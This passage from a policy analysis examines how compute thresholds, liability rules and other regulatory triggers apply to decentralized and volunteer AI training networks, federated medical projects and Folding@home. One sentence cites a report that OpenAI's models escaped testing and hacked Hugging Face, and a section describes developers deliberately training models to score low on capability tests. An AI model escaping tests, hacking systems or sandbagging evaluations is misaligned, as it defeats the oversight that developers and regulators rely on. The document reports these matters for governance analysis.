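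Networks without a company could use a legal form such as Wyoming's decentralized unincorporated nonprofit association, which the state created in 2024 for groups of at least 100 members. The association can own property and appear in court, and members are not liable for its debts merely because they belong to it. Token holders therefore have a reason to register, since doing so removes much of the risk of personal liability seen in the partnership cases.

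An anonymous group could ignore a rule requiring it to appoint a representative, or it could appoint a shell company with no influence over the network. The representative should therefore have to show that it can contact whoever controls the software and the training run. The duty to appoint one could burden a small open-source project with no money and no lawyer, so it should begin only when the network starts paying people or passes a size limit.

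### Strict liability and compulsory insurance

Under strict liability, the operator would pay for certain serious harms even if it had been careful. This appeals to regulators who don't know which precautions work, because it leaves the choice to the operator. The operator's incentive is limited by what it can pay, however. If an accident that causes a loss L has probability p, and the operator has assets of W, its expected payment is

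$$E = p \times \min(L, W)$$

If a model has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $1 billion of damage, the expected damage is $1 million a year. An operator with assets of $5 million expects to pay only $5,000 a year, so it has little reason to spend more than that on safety. Compulsory insurance for $100 million would raise the expected payment to $100,000 a year, which the insurer would try to recover through the premium.

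Insurers have almost no record of catastrophic harm from open models to base that premium on. They might refuse to cover volunteer networks at all, which would make the insurance requirement a ban in practice. Large companies can afford premiums and survive lawsuits, so this design does the most to concentrate AI development. It also suits open models poorly, because the operator cannot withdraw a model or control how somebody modifies it. A narrower rule, limited to severe physical harm and to operators that skipped required tests, would keep some of the incentive with less risk to open-source work. Operators without assets or a known identity would still escape it.

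### A safe harbor for contributors

People who only lend hardware need a clear promise that they will not take on the operator's liability. A safe harbor based on the amount of hardware could fail to protect them. For example, a limit of 16 H100s per cluster would have excluded every contributor to Covenant-72B, because each used at least eight B200s, which perform about as much 16-bit arithmetic as 18 H100s.

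A liability test based on control seems better. It would protect contributors who did not choose the model, approve its release or knowingly submit harmful updates. Governments could offer this protection only if the network has a legal representative. Contributors would then have a reason to prefer networks with an accountable operator, and operators that refused to identify themselves would find it harder to recruit.

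The weakness is that one organization could pose as many independent contributors. Lidin and colleagues counted 70 identifiers on the blockchain but could not say exactly how many people took part, because ownership of an identifier can change. Requiring identity checks only for large token payments would expose some false contributors without making everyone register. Privacy advocates would still object, because a list of an unpopular project's supporters could be used to intimidate them.

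### Duties on exchanges and hosts

Authorities could also act against the companies that a network depends on. Contributors to Covenant-72B sent their updates through Cloudflare, and Psyche lets contributors fetch saved versions of a model from Hugging Face. Crypto exchanges convert a network's rewards into ordinary money, and the larger ones already verify their customers. A regulator's warning could lead a host to suspend storage for an unlicensed run, or an exchange to stop trading the network's token.

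Blocking a network's token from major exchanges is the only one of these designs that might work against an anonymous operator. It could also work quickly. The Block reports that Bittensor's token fell 15% on the day Covenant AI announced its departure, so losing access to major exchanges would probably reduce rewards sharply. But Bittensor supports many unrelated projects, and blocking its token would harm all of them because of one training run. Members could also trade directly with one another or move their files to a host abroad.

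Holding hosts liable raises the larger free speech problem. A company that faces fines for keeping a dangerous model, but none for removing a harmless one, will remove too much. Hosts should have to act only on a specific official order that the publisher can challenge in court, and should not have to examine every upload for signs of decentralized training. An order that stops the exchange of updates during an illegal training run is easier to justify than one that bans a finished model that researchers may learn from.

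A network with no operator, token or central host would leave only its contributors to pursue. Between 2003 and 2008, the American music industry similarly sued about 35,000 people for sharing songs. It then abandoned the campaign, and file sharing continued.

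## Triggers based on capability, deployment or company size

Most of the duties discussed so far apply only above a threshold of training compute. If regulators cannot add up the compute used to train a model across many sites, they could instead decide whom to regulate based on what the model can do, how many people use it, how large its developer is, or how much compute goes into running it. None of these requires reconstructing a split training run, but regulators would learn some of them only after a volunteer network had published its model.

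### Other reasons to doubt compute thresholds

Compute thresholds have problems other than training spread over many sites, and in 2026 one of them is probably more urgent. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote that most Claude models released this year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. That figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong discussion. Another participant pointed out that the largest Claude models could still have used more.

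SB 53's threshold is also 10²⁶ operations, so Anthropic may not have to publish a transparency report for some of its leading models. Kaplan attributes most of the recent gains in capability to better algorithms, but still thinks compute may be the most important resource for AI research.

A fixed threshold can also become too strict and too lenient at the same time. *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, a late 2024 essay by the policy writer Dean Ball in Hyperdimensional, argues that cheaper hardware brings more small companies above the threshold. Raising the threshold then exempts small models that better methods have made just as capable.

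Both complaints are now being made in the United States. Anthropic's draft federal bill would treat models above 10²⁵ FLOP as frontier models, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that Sacks, a former Trump administration adviser, objects that the threshold would burden smaller developers and is about 100 times below the leading models. That would put the leading models at about 10²⁷ FLOP, which is hard to reconcile with Kaplan's figure for most Claude models, though it may be right for the largest ones.

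The AI company Cohere objected more broadly in *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) that compute measures neither capability nor risk. One of its examples is Falcon 180B, which did worse than Llama 3 8B despite having more than 20 times as many parameters. However, Falcon took only about five times as much compute to train, because Meta trained the smaller model on far more text.

### A volunteer model just below the line

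Suppose a foundation coordinates volunteers who train a model with 100 billion parameters on 15.8 trillion tokens. The training compute is

$$6 \times 10^{11} \times 1.58 \times 10^{13} \approx 9.5 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}$$

The run's compute is 5% below the EU's threshold for systemic risk and about 20 times that used for Covenant-72B. Training takes 200 days. The foundation has no revenue and publishes the parameters under an open-source license as soon as training ends. Based on compute alone, the foundation has only the EU's lighter duties and none in California.

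### Dangerous capabilities

A capability trigger would apply if tests showed that a model could, for example, help an amateur make a biological weapon. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a test in which novices attempt simulated versions of the main steps, some with the model and some without. The testers compare how often each group succeeds. Some developers specify in advance which capabilities would pose an intolerable risk without safeguards.

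Such trials need a lot of people. If 10% of novices succeed without the model and 20% succeed with it, the number required in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference is about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.8)}{(0.2 - 0.1)^2} \approx 200$$

The foundation would probably need outside help. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that Britain's AI Security Institute tests models before release by agreement with their developers. The institute could offer the same service to a volunteer network.

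Testers could examine saved versions of a model during training. In a network like the one behind Covenant-72B, however, every contributor trains a copy of the model, so dozens of strangers might already have the parameters by the time a test gave a worrying result. The foundation could stop the run and withhold any final fine-tuning, but any contributor could publish the latest shared version.

Pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, would be an early signal that is easier to obtain. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they can better understand and monitor their models. A volunteer network could measure loss easily, since its validators already test whether updates improve the model. But Kaplan points out that loss does not reflect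 reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve science problems.

The EU AI Act already lets the Commission designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it was trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The criteria in the Act's Annex XIII include the number of parameters, the quality and size of the training data, benchmark results and the number of users. The foundation could therefore still face the heavier duties if it stopped training 5% short of the threshold.

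A volunteer model may still avoid the systemic-risk duties in practice. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models instead of by a fixed figure, as the Center for Data Innovation notes. A volunteer model could be dangerous while well behind the leading models, and it would fall further behind every year without becoming safer. If the Commission did designate it, the foundation would take on the duties. The Commission could also ask the foundation to withdraw the model, but by then other people would have copies.

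### Deliberately poor test results

A developer that wants to avoid a capability trigger can try to make its model score low on the test. It could have the model tested without useful tools, leave out fine-tuning that would bring out a skill, or train the model to answer certain questions badly. Staying below a compute threshold usually means accepting a weaker model, but a developer can get a low test score without removing the skill from the model.

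Testers can respond by fine-tuning the model themselves before they test it. Using 1% of the compute in the example would take about 67,000 H100-hours at 40% utilization, or about $130,000 at $2 an hour. They should do this for any open model, because the public can fine-tune it too. Volunteer networks have some reason to show off their models' general abilities, since good results attract contributors, but they could still understate dangerous abilities.

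### Number of users

A deployment trigger would apply once enough people used the model. Under Annex XIII, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market when its provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

A company that sells access through accounts can count its users, but the foundation can count only downloads. A single download might go to a student who never opens the file or to a business that serves a million people. Companies that host the model for others have better figures, but these would arrive months after publication. A regulator could then require the hosts to block dangerous requests, but this would not affect people who run the model on their own servers.

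A deployment trigger suits harms that grow with use, such as bad medical advice. It is much less suitable for a weapon that one user could build, or for accidents before release. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's models escaped testing and hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts many open models. A rule that applied only once a model had users would not have covered them.

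### The developer's size

Revenue and spending are easier to check than capabilities or downloads, and last year's accounts are available before a training run begins. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that the law should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. This would work well for a company that trains across its own data centers, because its duties would stay the same however it divided the work.

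California uses a size test only in addition to its compute threshold. Lawmakers added a $100 million revenue threshold to SB 53 to spare small startups, according to a California State Assembly analysis. They then raised it to $500 million in response to opponents, according to a later Assembly analysis.

Michigan's House Bill 4668 uses spending thresholds instead of compute. It would cover any entity that had spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model, according to the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. Training in the example takes about 6.7 million H100 hours, worth some $13 million at $2 an hour. If donated chip time counts as spending, the foundation in the example would meet the $5 million threshold but fall far short of $100 million, so the bill would not apply. Counting the contributors' own finances would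 be a poor fix, because a server lent by one large company would then be enough to bring the network under the bill.

A size test is based on the assumption that only rich developers can build dangerous models. *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges in its findings that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future. Volunteer networks could eventually build dangerous models too.

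### Compute used to run the model

Developers can make a model more capable after training by letting it reason for longer or attempt a task many times. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that a capability needing 10²⁶ FLOP of training when the model answers in one pass might need only 10²⁴ with enough extra computation during use. According to the paper, all existing compute thresholds apply to training, not inference.

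An inference trigger could be based on the compute used for one task or the total for all users. At two operations per parameter for each token, an answer of 10,000 tokens from the volunteers' model takes 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. Making 1,000 attempts and keeping the best takes 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. A service that produced a trillion tokens a day with the same model would use as much compute in seven weeks as the whole training run, even if every request was simple. The total mostly reflects how heavily a service is used, so compute per task seems the better guide to capability.

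*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes combining the two kinds of compute in a weighted sum of logarithms:

$$I = a \log_{10} C_{\text{training}} + b \log_{10} C_{\text{inference}}$$

The paper presents this as an imperfect approximation, and the result depends heavily on the weights a and b. With equal weights, 1,000 attempts would raise the score as much as 1,000 times the training compute, which seems far too much.

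The foundation could not report this figure for an open model, because it doesn't know what others do with their copies. A cloud provider could measure how much computing a customer rents, but could not easily tell how much goes into each task. The trigger would therefore apply to hosts and heavy users, not to the volunteers.

| Trigger | Who could establish it for the volunteers' model | When | Does it apply to the foundation? |
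|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The foundation, from its plans | Before training | No, the total is 5% too low |
| Dangerous capabilities | Outside testers | During training at the earliest | Only if the tests detect them |
| Number of users | Hosts and companies that build on the model | Months after release | Possibly, but too late to withdraw the model |
| Developer's size | Anyone with access to the accounts | Before training | No |
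| Inference compute | Cloud providers and users | During use | No, though it might apply to hosts |

### Compute as a first filter

The main argument for keeping compute thresholds is that regulators can apply them before training begins. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* points out that developers can estimate training compute before they start and that others can verify it afterwards. It recommends using the threshold to decide which models need closer scrutiny, not as a measure of danger. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that this lets regulators ask for a risk assessment before a run begins and leave smaller runs alone. Another argument is that capability tests find only the dangers that somebody thought to test for. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would therefore keep compute as the primary trigger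 and use test results to adjust the threshold over time.

A compute threshold is also fairly expensive to evade. A developer can train a weaker model or hide part of the run, and Rahman's estimates suggest that hiding a run of 10²⁵ FLOP across small sites would roughly triple its cost. But distillation and extra inference are cheaper ways to increase capability without raising the official compute total. A developer near the threshold can also cut its compute by 5% and lose almost no capability. Outsiders could in principle verify the figures, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that the EU, the United States and Britain all relied on developers' own reports.

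The California Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change SB 53's definitions. According to the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, it must consider whether developers can tell early and simply if the law covers them, and whether outsiders can check. Those criteria favor compute and revenue over capability tests. The decision matters beyond California because SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026).

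### Combining triggers

A law covers fewer developers if they must meet two tests than if either one is enough. SB 53's heavier duties apply only to developers with both high compute and high revenue, so the foundation would escape them even if it trained a model with ten times the compute of California's threshold. In the EU, either high compute or designation is enough, which is less predictable for developers but can cover the volunteers' model.

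The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot initiative, combines triggers based on company size and capability. It lists criteria such as a valuation above $10 billion, more than 500 AI staff or training above 10²⁶ FLOP. The company must also have "Exclusive Operational Control" over a sufficiently capable system. Nobody has exclusive control over a model that anyone can download, so the initiative would probably not cover most open models.

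A low compute threshold with light duties, followed by a capability test, seems the most promising combination for volunteer networks. If the threshold were 10²⁴ FLOP, the foundation would reach it about 21 days into its run. It would have to notify a regulator in advance and provide saved versions for testing, which would leave nearly six months to find a problem before the planned release. Only a bad result would bring heavier duties. The network would also have to keep contributors from holding complete copies of the model, or a bad result might come too late. Testing would burden the regulator too, since many more models exceed 10²⁴ FLOP than 10²⁵.

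California officials proposed broader measures in November 2026. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes recommendations for baseline standards for all AI companies, independent testing throughout training and deployment, and state power to order an emergency shutdown. Testing during training would help with the volunteers' model if the rules treated the foundation as an AI company. A shutdown order could stop the training run or a hosted service, but not the copies on other people's computers.

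## Burdens on federated learning, volunteer science and ordinary research

Hospitals, universities and science volunteers have pooled computers across many sites for years, for reasons unrelated to avoiding AI rules. Their projects can look much like a split training run, with many small sites, periodic updates and one joint result. A regulator looking for hidden training could therefore burden these projects by accident.

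### How the projects work

Federated learning trains one model on data that stay with their owners. A coordinator sends the current model to every participant. Each participant trains it for a while on its own data and sends back the changed model, and the coordinator takes a weighted average:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\theta_k$$

Here θₖ is the model from participant k, nₖ is the number of training examples that participant has, and n is the total. The cycle then repeats. Google improves the word suggestions on its phone keyboard this way, so it does not have to collect what people type. DiLoCo is a variant of the same method, so the two are hard to tell apart from outside.

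Medicine has some of the best-documented cases of federated learning. In *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection*, Pati, Baid and colleagues (2022) describe a project that used scans of 6,314 patients from 71 sites on six continents to build a model that outlines glioblastoma, a rare and deadly brain tumor. Sixteen sites supplied public scans for a starting model, 49 others trained it further on their own computers, and six only tested it. Compared with the starting model, the final model outlined the part of the tumor that matters most to surgeons 33% better on scans held back at the training sites and 27% better on scans at the six test-only sites. In a survey, 88% of the training sites reported using a dedicated workstation.

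Many federations are smaller. *Real-world federated learning for brain imaging scientists* describes a network of computers in Brussels, Greifswald and Prague, each with one gaming graphics card. *Navigating real-world challenges* describes a pathology project across four countries in which one participant had an Nvidia server with A100 chips and another had a workstation with a single 12-gigabyte graphics card.

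Volunteer computing divides a large calculation into pieces that people's own machines can handle. Folding@home sends short stretches of protein simulations to volunteers' computers, which return the results. BOINC, software from the University of California, Berkeley, lets other science projects do the same. *Citizen Scientists Create an Exascale Computer to Combat COVID-19* (2020) reports that more than a million people joined Folding@home during the pandemic. At its peak it had over 280,000 graphics cards and 4.8 million processor cores, according to Folding@home's *2020 in review and happy new year 2021*, and it produced 0.1 seconds of simulated protein motion, over 100,000 times as much data as a typical simulation paper.

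*Folding@Home Reaches Exascale* (Shilov, 2020) reports a network speed of more than 1.5 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. That figure counts every machine that had returned work in the previous 50 days, so the speed at any moment may have been lower. Folding@home does not train a model, so its computers never merge copies of one.

### Four projects and the registration limits

The table compares Folding@home with three hypothetical projects. The hospital federation has as many training sites as the glioblastoma project, with one RTX 4090 gaming card at each. The open-model collective trains a model the size of INTELLECT-1, using 6 × 10²² FLOP.

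| Project | Hardware | Each site | All sites together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital federation | 49 hospitals, one RTX 4090 each | 0.33 H100-equivalents, 24 GB | 16.4 H100-equivalents, 1,176 GB |
| Folding@home in 2020 | 280,000 graphics cards, mostly in homes | Usually one or two cards | Roughly 1,000 H100-equivalents or more |
| University grid | 10 departments, eight H100s each | 8 H100-equivalents, 640 GB | 80 H100-equivalents, 6,400 GB |
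| Open-model collective | 12 members, eight H100s each | 8 H100-equivalents, 640 GB | 96 H100-equivalents, 7,680 GB |

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets registration limits of 16 H100-equivalents and 1,280 gigabytes of memory. No single site exceeds either limit, but the draft also treats chips at different sites as one cluster if their connections add up to more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they are "networked to perform workloads together".

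That wording would include the hospital federation, though with two fewer hospitals it would fall below the limit. Scher and colleagues do not consider it overly onerous for owners of small clusters to move their chips to a larger data center. But moving the hospitals' chips would defeat the purpose of the federation, because patients' scans would have to leave the hospitals to reach them. The draft allows special treatment for medical technology only in its limits on training runs, so the hospitals would still have to register.

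The university would probably have to register even if its departments never shared a job, because a fast campus network can easily exceed 25 gigabits per second. Under the draft, governments should also avoid keeping AI chips alongside other computers in registered facilities. Many university machine rooms contain both, though Scher and colleagues concede that separating them may not be worth the trouble.

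It is less clear whether Folding@home would count as a cluster. Its computers do not depend on one another, but they work on a shared project through a network, and the definition of a cluster is not limited to training. Scher and colleagues presumably did not intend to include it, since they call monitoring consumer computers morally undesirable. Adding a sentence to the definition that excludes independent calculations would make this clear.

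The wording is meant to include projects like the open-model collective, though the collective's run is only 0.6% of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The US and Chinese inspectors who approve such runs would have to be physically present at the training facility, and the collective has twelve facilities. It would also have to show the inspectors its code and training data and use only methods on an approved list. A group of volunteers would probably abandon the run rather than meet these requirements.

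Rahman points out that research workstations and standard eight-chip servers with 640 gigabytes are well below the memory limit. That is true of servers with H100s, but eight of Nvidia's newer B200 chips have 1,536 gigabytes. A department that replaced its old server with a B200 server would have to register it, even if the department worked alone.

### Other measures applied to the same projects

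A rule that added up only chips working on the same model would be fairer to Folding@home and the university. Folding@home doesn't train a model, and the university would exceed the limit only when a job used more than two of its servers. The hospitals and the collective would still exceed the limit of 16 H100-equivalents.

Workload classifiers would affect the university most. The classifier that Rahman and Tajdari tested detects training, whatever its purpose. If the university ran 1,000 jobs a month and half of them were training, the classifier would flag about 510 at the error rates in their tests, including 495 harmless training jobs and 15 jobs that were not training. If explaining each flag took half an hour, the university would spend about 255 hours a month on it. Classifiers run by cloud providers would not affect the hospitals or Folding@home's volunteers, because they mostly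 own their machines.

Mandatory attestation would be a problem for all four projects, because Nvidia's monitoring service does not offer it for gaming cards or H100s. At the RTX 4090's launch price, the hospitals' cards would have cost about $78,000 in total. Replacing them with data center chips at $25,000 each, roughly the price of an H100, would cost $1.2 million. Newer chips that support attestation may cost more. Folding@home would lose nearly all its volunteers.

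None of the projects would need an operator license if the requirement began at 10²⁵ FLOP of training. But if the threshold counted all operations, not just training, Folding@home would need a license after about 116 days at 10¹⁸ operations per second.

| Project | Measures that would affect it | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital federation | Registration, common-workload rule, attestation | New paperwork at up to 49 hospitals, $1.2 million or more for chips, possibly the end of training on site |
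| Folding@home | Attestation, and registration on a literal reading | Loss of most volunteers, or an unworkable list of private computers |
| University grid | Registration, classifier flags, attestation, common-workload rule for its largest jobs | Inspections, regular inventories, about 255 staff hours a month |
| Open-model collective | Registration, common-workload rule, classifier flags if it rents chips, attestation | Disclosure of members and hardware, or abandonment of the run under the draft treaty |

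### What researchers say about costs

The dollar and staff-time figures above are only illustrations. Nobody appears to have published a study of what these measures would cost federated or volunteer projects. Rahman rated how much each measure would burden everyone else but did not consider projects that share work across institutions.

Researchers who run medical federations describe heavy administrative work, though they were not writing about compute rules. *Federated learning’s uncomfortable truth* (Peltonen and Chomutare, 2026) describes a network of nine institutions in five Nordic and Baltic countries that set out to train language models on health records. Most of the budget had to go to coordination, governance and helping specialists understand one another. Configuring firewalls alone took weeks, and every model update needed a security review. Peltonen and Chomutare complain that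 the research literature systematically underreports these burdens.

Pati and colleagues had a similar experience. Security officers at the participating hospitals interviewed the team, and the hospitals could examine the software's source code before joining. The team warns that without automated tools, the amount of coordination will remain "a huge roadblock". An attestation program that reports to an outside server would presumably need the same reviews.

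Privacy advocates do not seem to have taken a public position on how these measures would affect federated learning. Earlier privacy complaints were about identity checks on cloud customers. Hospitals have a more specific reason to worry, because an attacker can sometimes recover patient information from a model or its updates. If a regulator required hospitals to store every update as evidence, it would create a new collection of sensitive material.

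### Exemptions and their loopholes

**A minimum size per participant** would help the hospitals and Folding@home. For example, a common-workload rule could ignore participants with no more than one H100-equivalent. An H100 has enough memory to train a model of about 5 billion parameters, so exempt participants could train a larger one only by splitting each copy over the internet, which is very inefficient. The exemption should also limit memory, because three older A100s count as slightly less than one H100 but can together hold a model three times as large.

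One developer could exploit the exemption by posing as many participants. It would need at least 3,300 of them to reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, and more to make up for the losses from merging. To prevent this, the regulator would have to count all machines with the same owner as one participant. Raising the minimum to eight H100s would help the university and the collective as well, but it would exempt sites half the size of those used by Rahman's evader.

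**Exemptions by purpose** are politically attractive, since few people want to obstruct cancer research, but they are hard to enforce because neither the hardware nor a classifier shows what a model is for. The boundaries are also vague. The Nordic and Baltic network wanted to find medical implants and drug side effects in patients' records, but a language model trained for that may have other uses. A developer could also set up a medical subsidiary and train a general model under its name.

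**A limit on model size** is easier to check, because a site's memory restricts what it can train. Even with 36 trillion tokens of text, a model with 1 billion parameters would take only

$$6 \times 10^{9} \times 3.6 \times 10^{13} \approx 2.2 \times 10^{23} \text{ FLOP}$$

to train. That is about a fifth of the amount at which the draft treaty bans training. Raising the limit to 10 billion parameters would exempt the collective's model, but it would also allow runs at more than twice the treaty's limit. With either limit, a developer could train many small expert models separately and join them later. The exemption should therefore end if someone combines the models into a larger one.

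**A single filing by the coordinator** would spare the other participants most of the paperwork. The glioblastoma team already had much of the necessary information because it had identified a technical contact and assessed the computers at each hospital. *Federated learning in cancer imaging* recommends that federations keep training logs and define who starts training and who approves updates, which would also help a regulator. But a dishonest coordinator could leave out its largest sites. Asking a few randomly chosen participants to confirm their entries would discourage understatement but would not reveal omitted sites.

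Privacy-preserving reports could give the regulator the model's size, the number of chips and the total compute without revealing participants' names, training data or model updates. Folding@home could report totals without identifying volunteers. Some federations may encrypt each participant's update so that the coordinator sees only the sum. This encryption protects patients' privacy, but it could hide a participant that is using a large cluster instead of the workstation it declared.

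Pati and colleagues' federation used trusted execution environments, protected areas of a processor that can prove which program is running inside them. A federation could use these to sign a statement that it was training a small model, but the statement would not show what was running outside the protected areas.

**A research safe harbor** would suit the university better, because most of its work involves neither outside partners nor patient data. The university could register once for the whole campus and ignore flags on any training job below 10²² FLOP. One of its eight-H100 servers would take about five weeks to reach that amount at 40% utilization, so most routine jobs would qualify. A developer working with a laboratory could try to train a large model in a series of five-week jobs. To prevent this, the limit would have to apply to all training of the same model at any institution,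 and the university would have to record where each starting model came from.

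## When to act, and how strongly

Strict measures are easier to justify if volunteers or evaders will soon train dangerous models than if that is a decade away. Published runs give a fair idea of what volunteer networks can do, but there is no such evidence for hidden runs, because a successful one would leave no public record.

### How large volunteer runs have become

Covenant-72B, from March 2026, is still the largest decentralized training run whose compute is known. The model has 72.7 billion parameters and was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, which takes about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. Lidin and colleagues report that it scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, slightly above the 65.6% of Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. Clark calls the model "a bit old fashioned in 2026" in *ImportAI 449*, an AI newsletter.

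Covenant AI had to lengthen the run because it recruited too few contributors. Only about 20 trained at any one time. According to Cruz in *Orion-100B*, each needed a server that rents for about $50 an hour, so 20 servers cost roughly $24,000 a day. Reaching 10²⁵ FLOP in the same time would take more than 400 contributors.

Later projects have used cheaper hardware but far less compute. *Agora* (2026), from Pluralis Research, describes a run in which 330 computers, mostly with consumer graphics cards, trained Pluralis-8B in 40 days. The run was 63% as efficient as training on H100s in one place. Cruz's company, Macrocosmos, split a 100-billion-parameter model across single rented chips in five US data centers and stopped after two days because of the cost.

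| Run | Hardware | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | Up to 112 H100s | 6 × 10²² | 0.6% |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | About 160 B200s at a time | 4.8 × 10²³ | 4.8% |
| Orion-100B (mid-2026) | 48 A100s | 6.6 × 10²⁰ | 0.007% |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 330 mostly consumer machines | 2.6 × 10²² | 0.3% |

A small organization can undertake a larger training run without volunteers. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) describes an open model that the nonprofit Open Athena began training in August with a project team of ten. The planned run would use about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five times as much as Covenant-72B.

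Growth has not been smooth either. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) reports that after Covenant AI left Bittensor, the part of the network it had used was planning to train a trillion-parameter model. The next model published by that part of the network had 8.6 billion parameters. Contributors competed for 70 days to improve it, each choosing their own data, hardware and training time. Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* reports that the model averaged 62.3% on 11 tests, compared with 57.6% for Covenant-72B, but does not state how much compute was used. A regulator who watched only for larger models would have missed this improvement.

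The project's next model has 110 billion parameters, of which about 7.3 billion are active for each token, according to greyAll's *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis*. The model was still untrained in August. It would need 11 trillion training tokens to match the compute used to train Covenant-72B.

### How many years to the legal thresholds

Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that decentralized runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20 times a year. Frontier runs grew about five times a year. If the largest run uses C₀ and grows by a factor of g each year, it reaches a threshold C after

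$$t = \frac{\ln(C / C_0)}{\ln g} \text{ years}$$

The table starts from 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP in December 2026.

| Growth per year | Basis | Years to 10²⁵ FLOP | Years to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 times | Decentralized runs since 2020 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| 5 times | Frontier runs since 2020 | 1.9 | 3.3 |
| 2 times | A marked slowdown | 4.4 | 7.7 |

The middle row looks the most realistic. From INTELLECT-1 in late 2024 to Covenant-72B, the record rose eightfold in about 16 months, or just under fivefold a year. If it had grown at the faster rate since March, the largest run would now be around 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and no published volunteer run has come near that.

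One well-funded project could still afford a training run above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Kryś and colleagues put the venture funding of six startups in the field at about $145 million by mid-2025. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilization, 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $14 million and 10²⁶ about $140 million, so the startups could have paid for a run above the threshold if they had rented the chips.

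Epoch AI estimates the practical ceiling from two older networks. Folding@home's peak speed, kept up for 100 days, would give about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough to pass the EU's threshold but not California's. Bitcoin's equipment is worth about $30 billion, which would buy a data center capable of a run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI concludes that decentralized runs could become 50 to 5,000 times larger and that their fast growth could last three to six years. These two estimates are consistent only if growth slows, since at 20 times a year, runs would become 50 times larger in 1.3 years and 5,000 times larger in 2.8.

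Catching up with the frontier is further off. According to Epoch AI, the largest known run, Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly 1,000 times as much as Covenant-72B. If the growth trends for decentralized and frontier runs both held, the gap would shrink fourfold each year and close in about five years. If decentralized runs grew only as fast as frontier ones, it would never close. The gap is smaller for some leading models. Rahman cites an estimate of 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-5, about 140 times as much as Covenant-72B.

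Volunteers could also match the capability of models trained at a compute threshold before their own runs reach it. If they adopted better training methods as quickly as companies, cutting the compute they need by two-thirds a year, and their compute grew fivefold a year, they could match today's 10²⁵ FLOP models in about 13 months, well before a run of their own reached 10²⁵ FLOP.

### Disagreement about the urgency

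In the 2025 Transformer article *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, compute governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz call fears about decentralized training overstated. They argue that only around a dozen companies own enough data center computing power to train frontier models, even across many sites. Governments could track those companies' chip purchases, and the sites and the fiber connecting them would be too big to hide.

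That still seems right for frontier runs. It is less convincing for a run that barely passes a legal threshold, since Rahman's simulated evader reaches 10²⁵ FLOP with 34 small sites on ordinary internet connections. Heim and Pilz also rely on cloud providers sharing information to catch developers who split their work, but the US government has not set up a program for this. In the same article, Ege Erdil of Epoch AI cautions that reinforcement learning, which needs less communication, makes all of this highly uncertain.

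In a 2024 essay for Hyperdimensional, Ball argues the opposite, that thresholds are already failing. One example is a rule requiring customer checks above a published amount of compute, so evaders know exactly how small to make each part of a run. Ball also warns that attempts to control AI could drive development "into the dark". This is a good reason to be lenient with volunteer networks, which currently announce their plans and publish their results, but a weaker reason not to look for developers who already hide.

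Rahman wants governments to close the gaps before anyone has a reason to use them, since stricter rules could make evasion worthwhile and better methods keep making it easier. Waiting for an evader to run out of time would not help much, because even a six-month run would pass the thresholds.

Kryś and colleagues are less worried about volunteers. They would judge decentralized AI by its marginal risk, the danger it adds to what people can already do with other models. By that test, Covenant-72B adds very little danger, because companies and nonprofits publish better models. But they also complain that work on customer checks and workload monitoring is too slow to keep up with the risk of compute structuring. Leaving volunteers alone is compatible with preparing to detect evaders.

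### How long each measure takes

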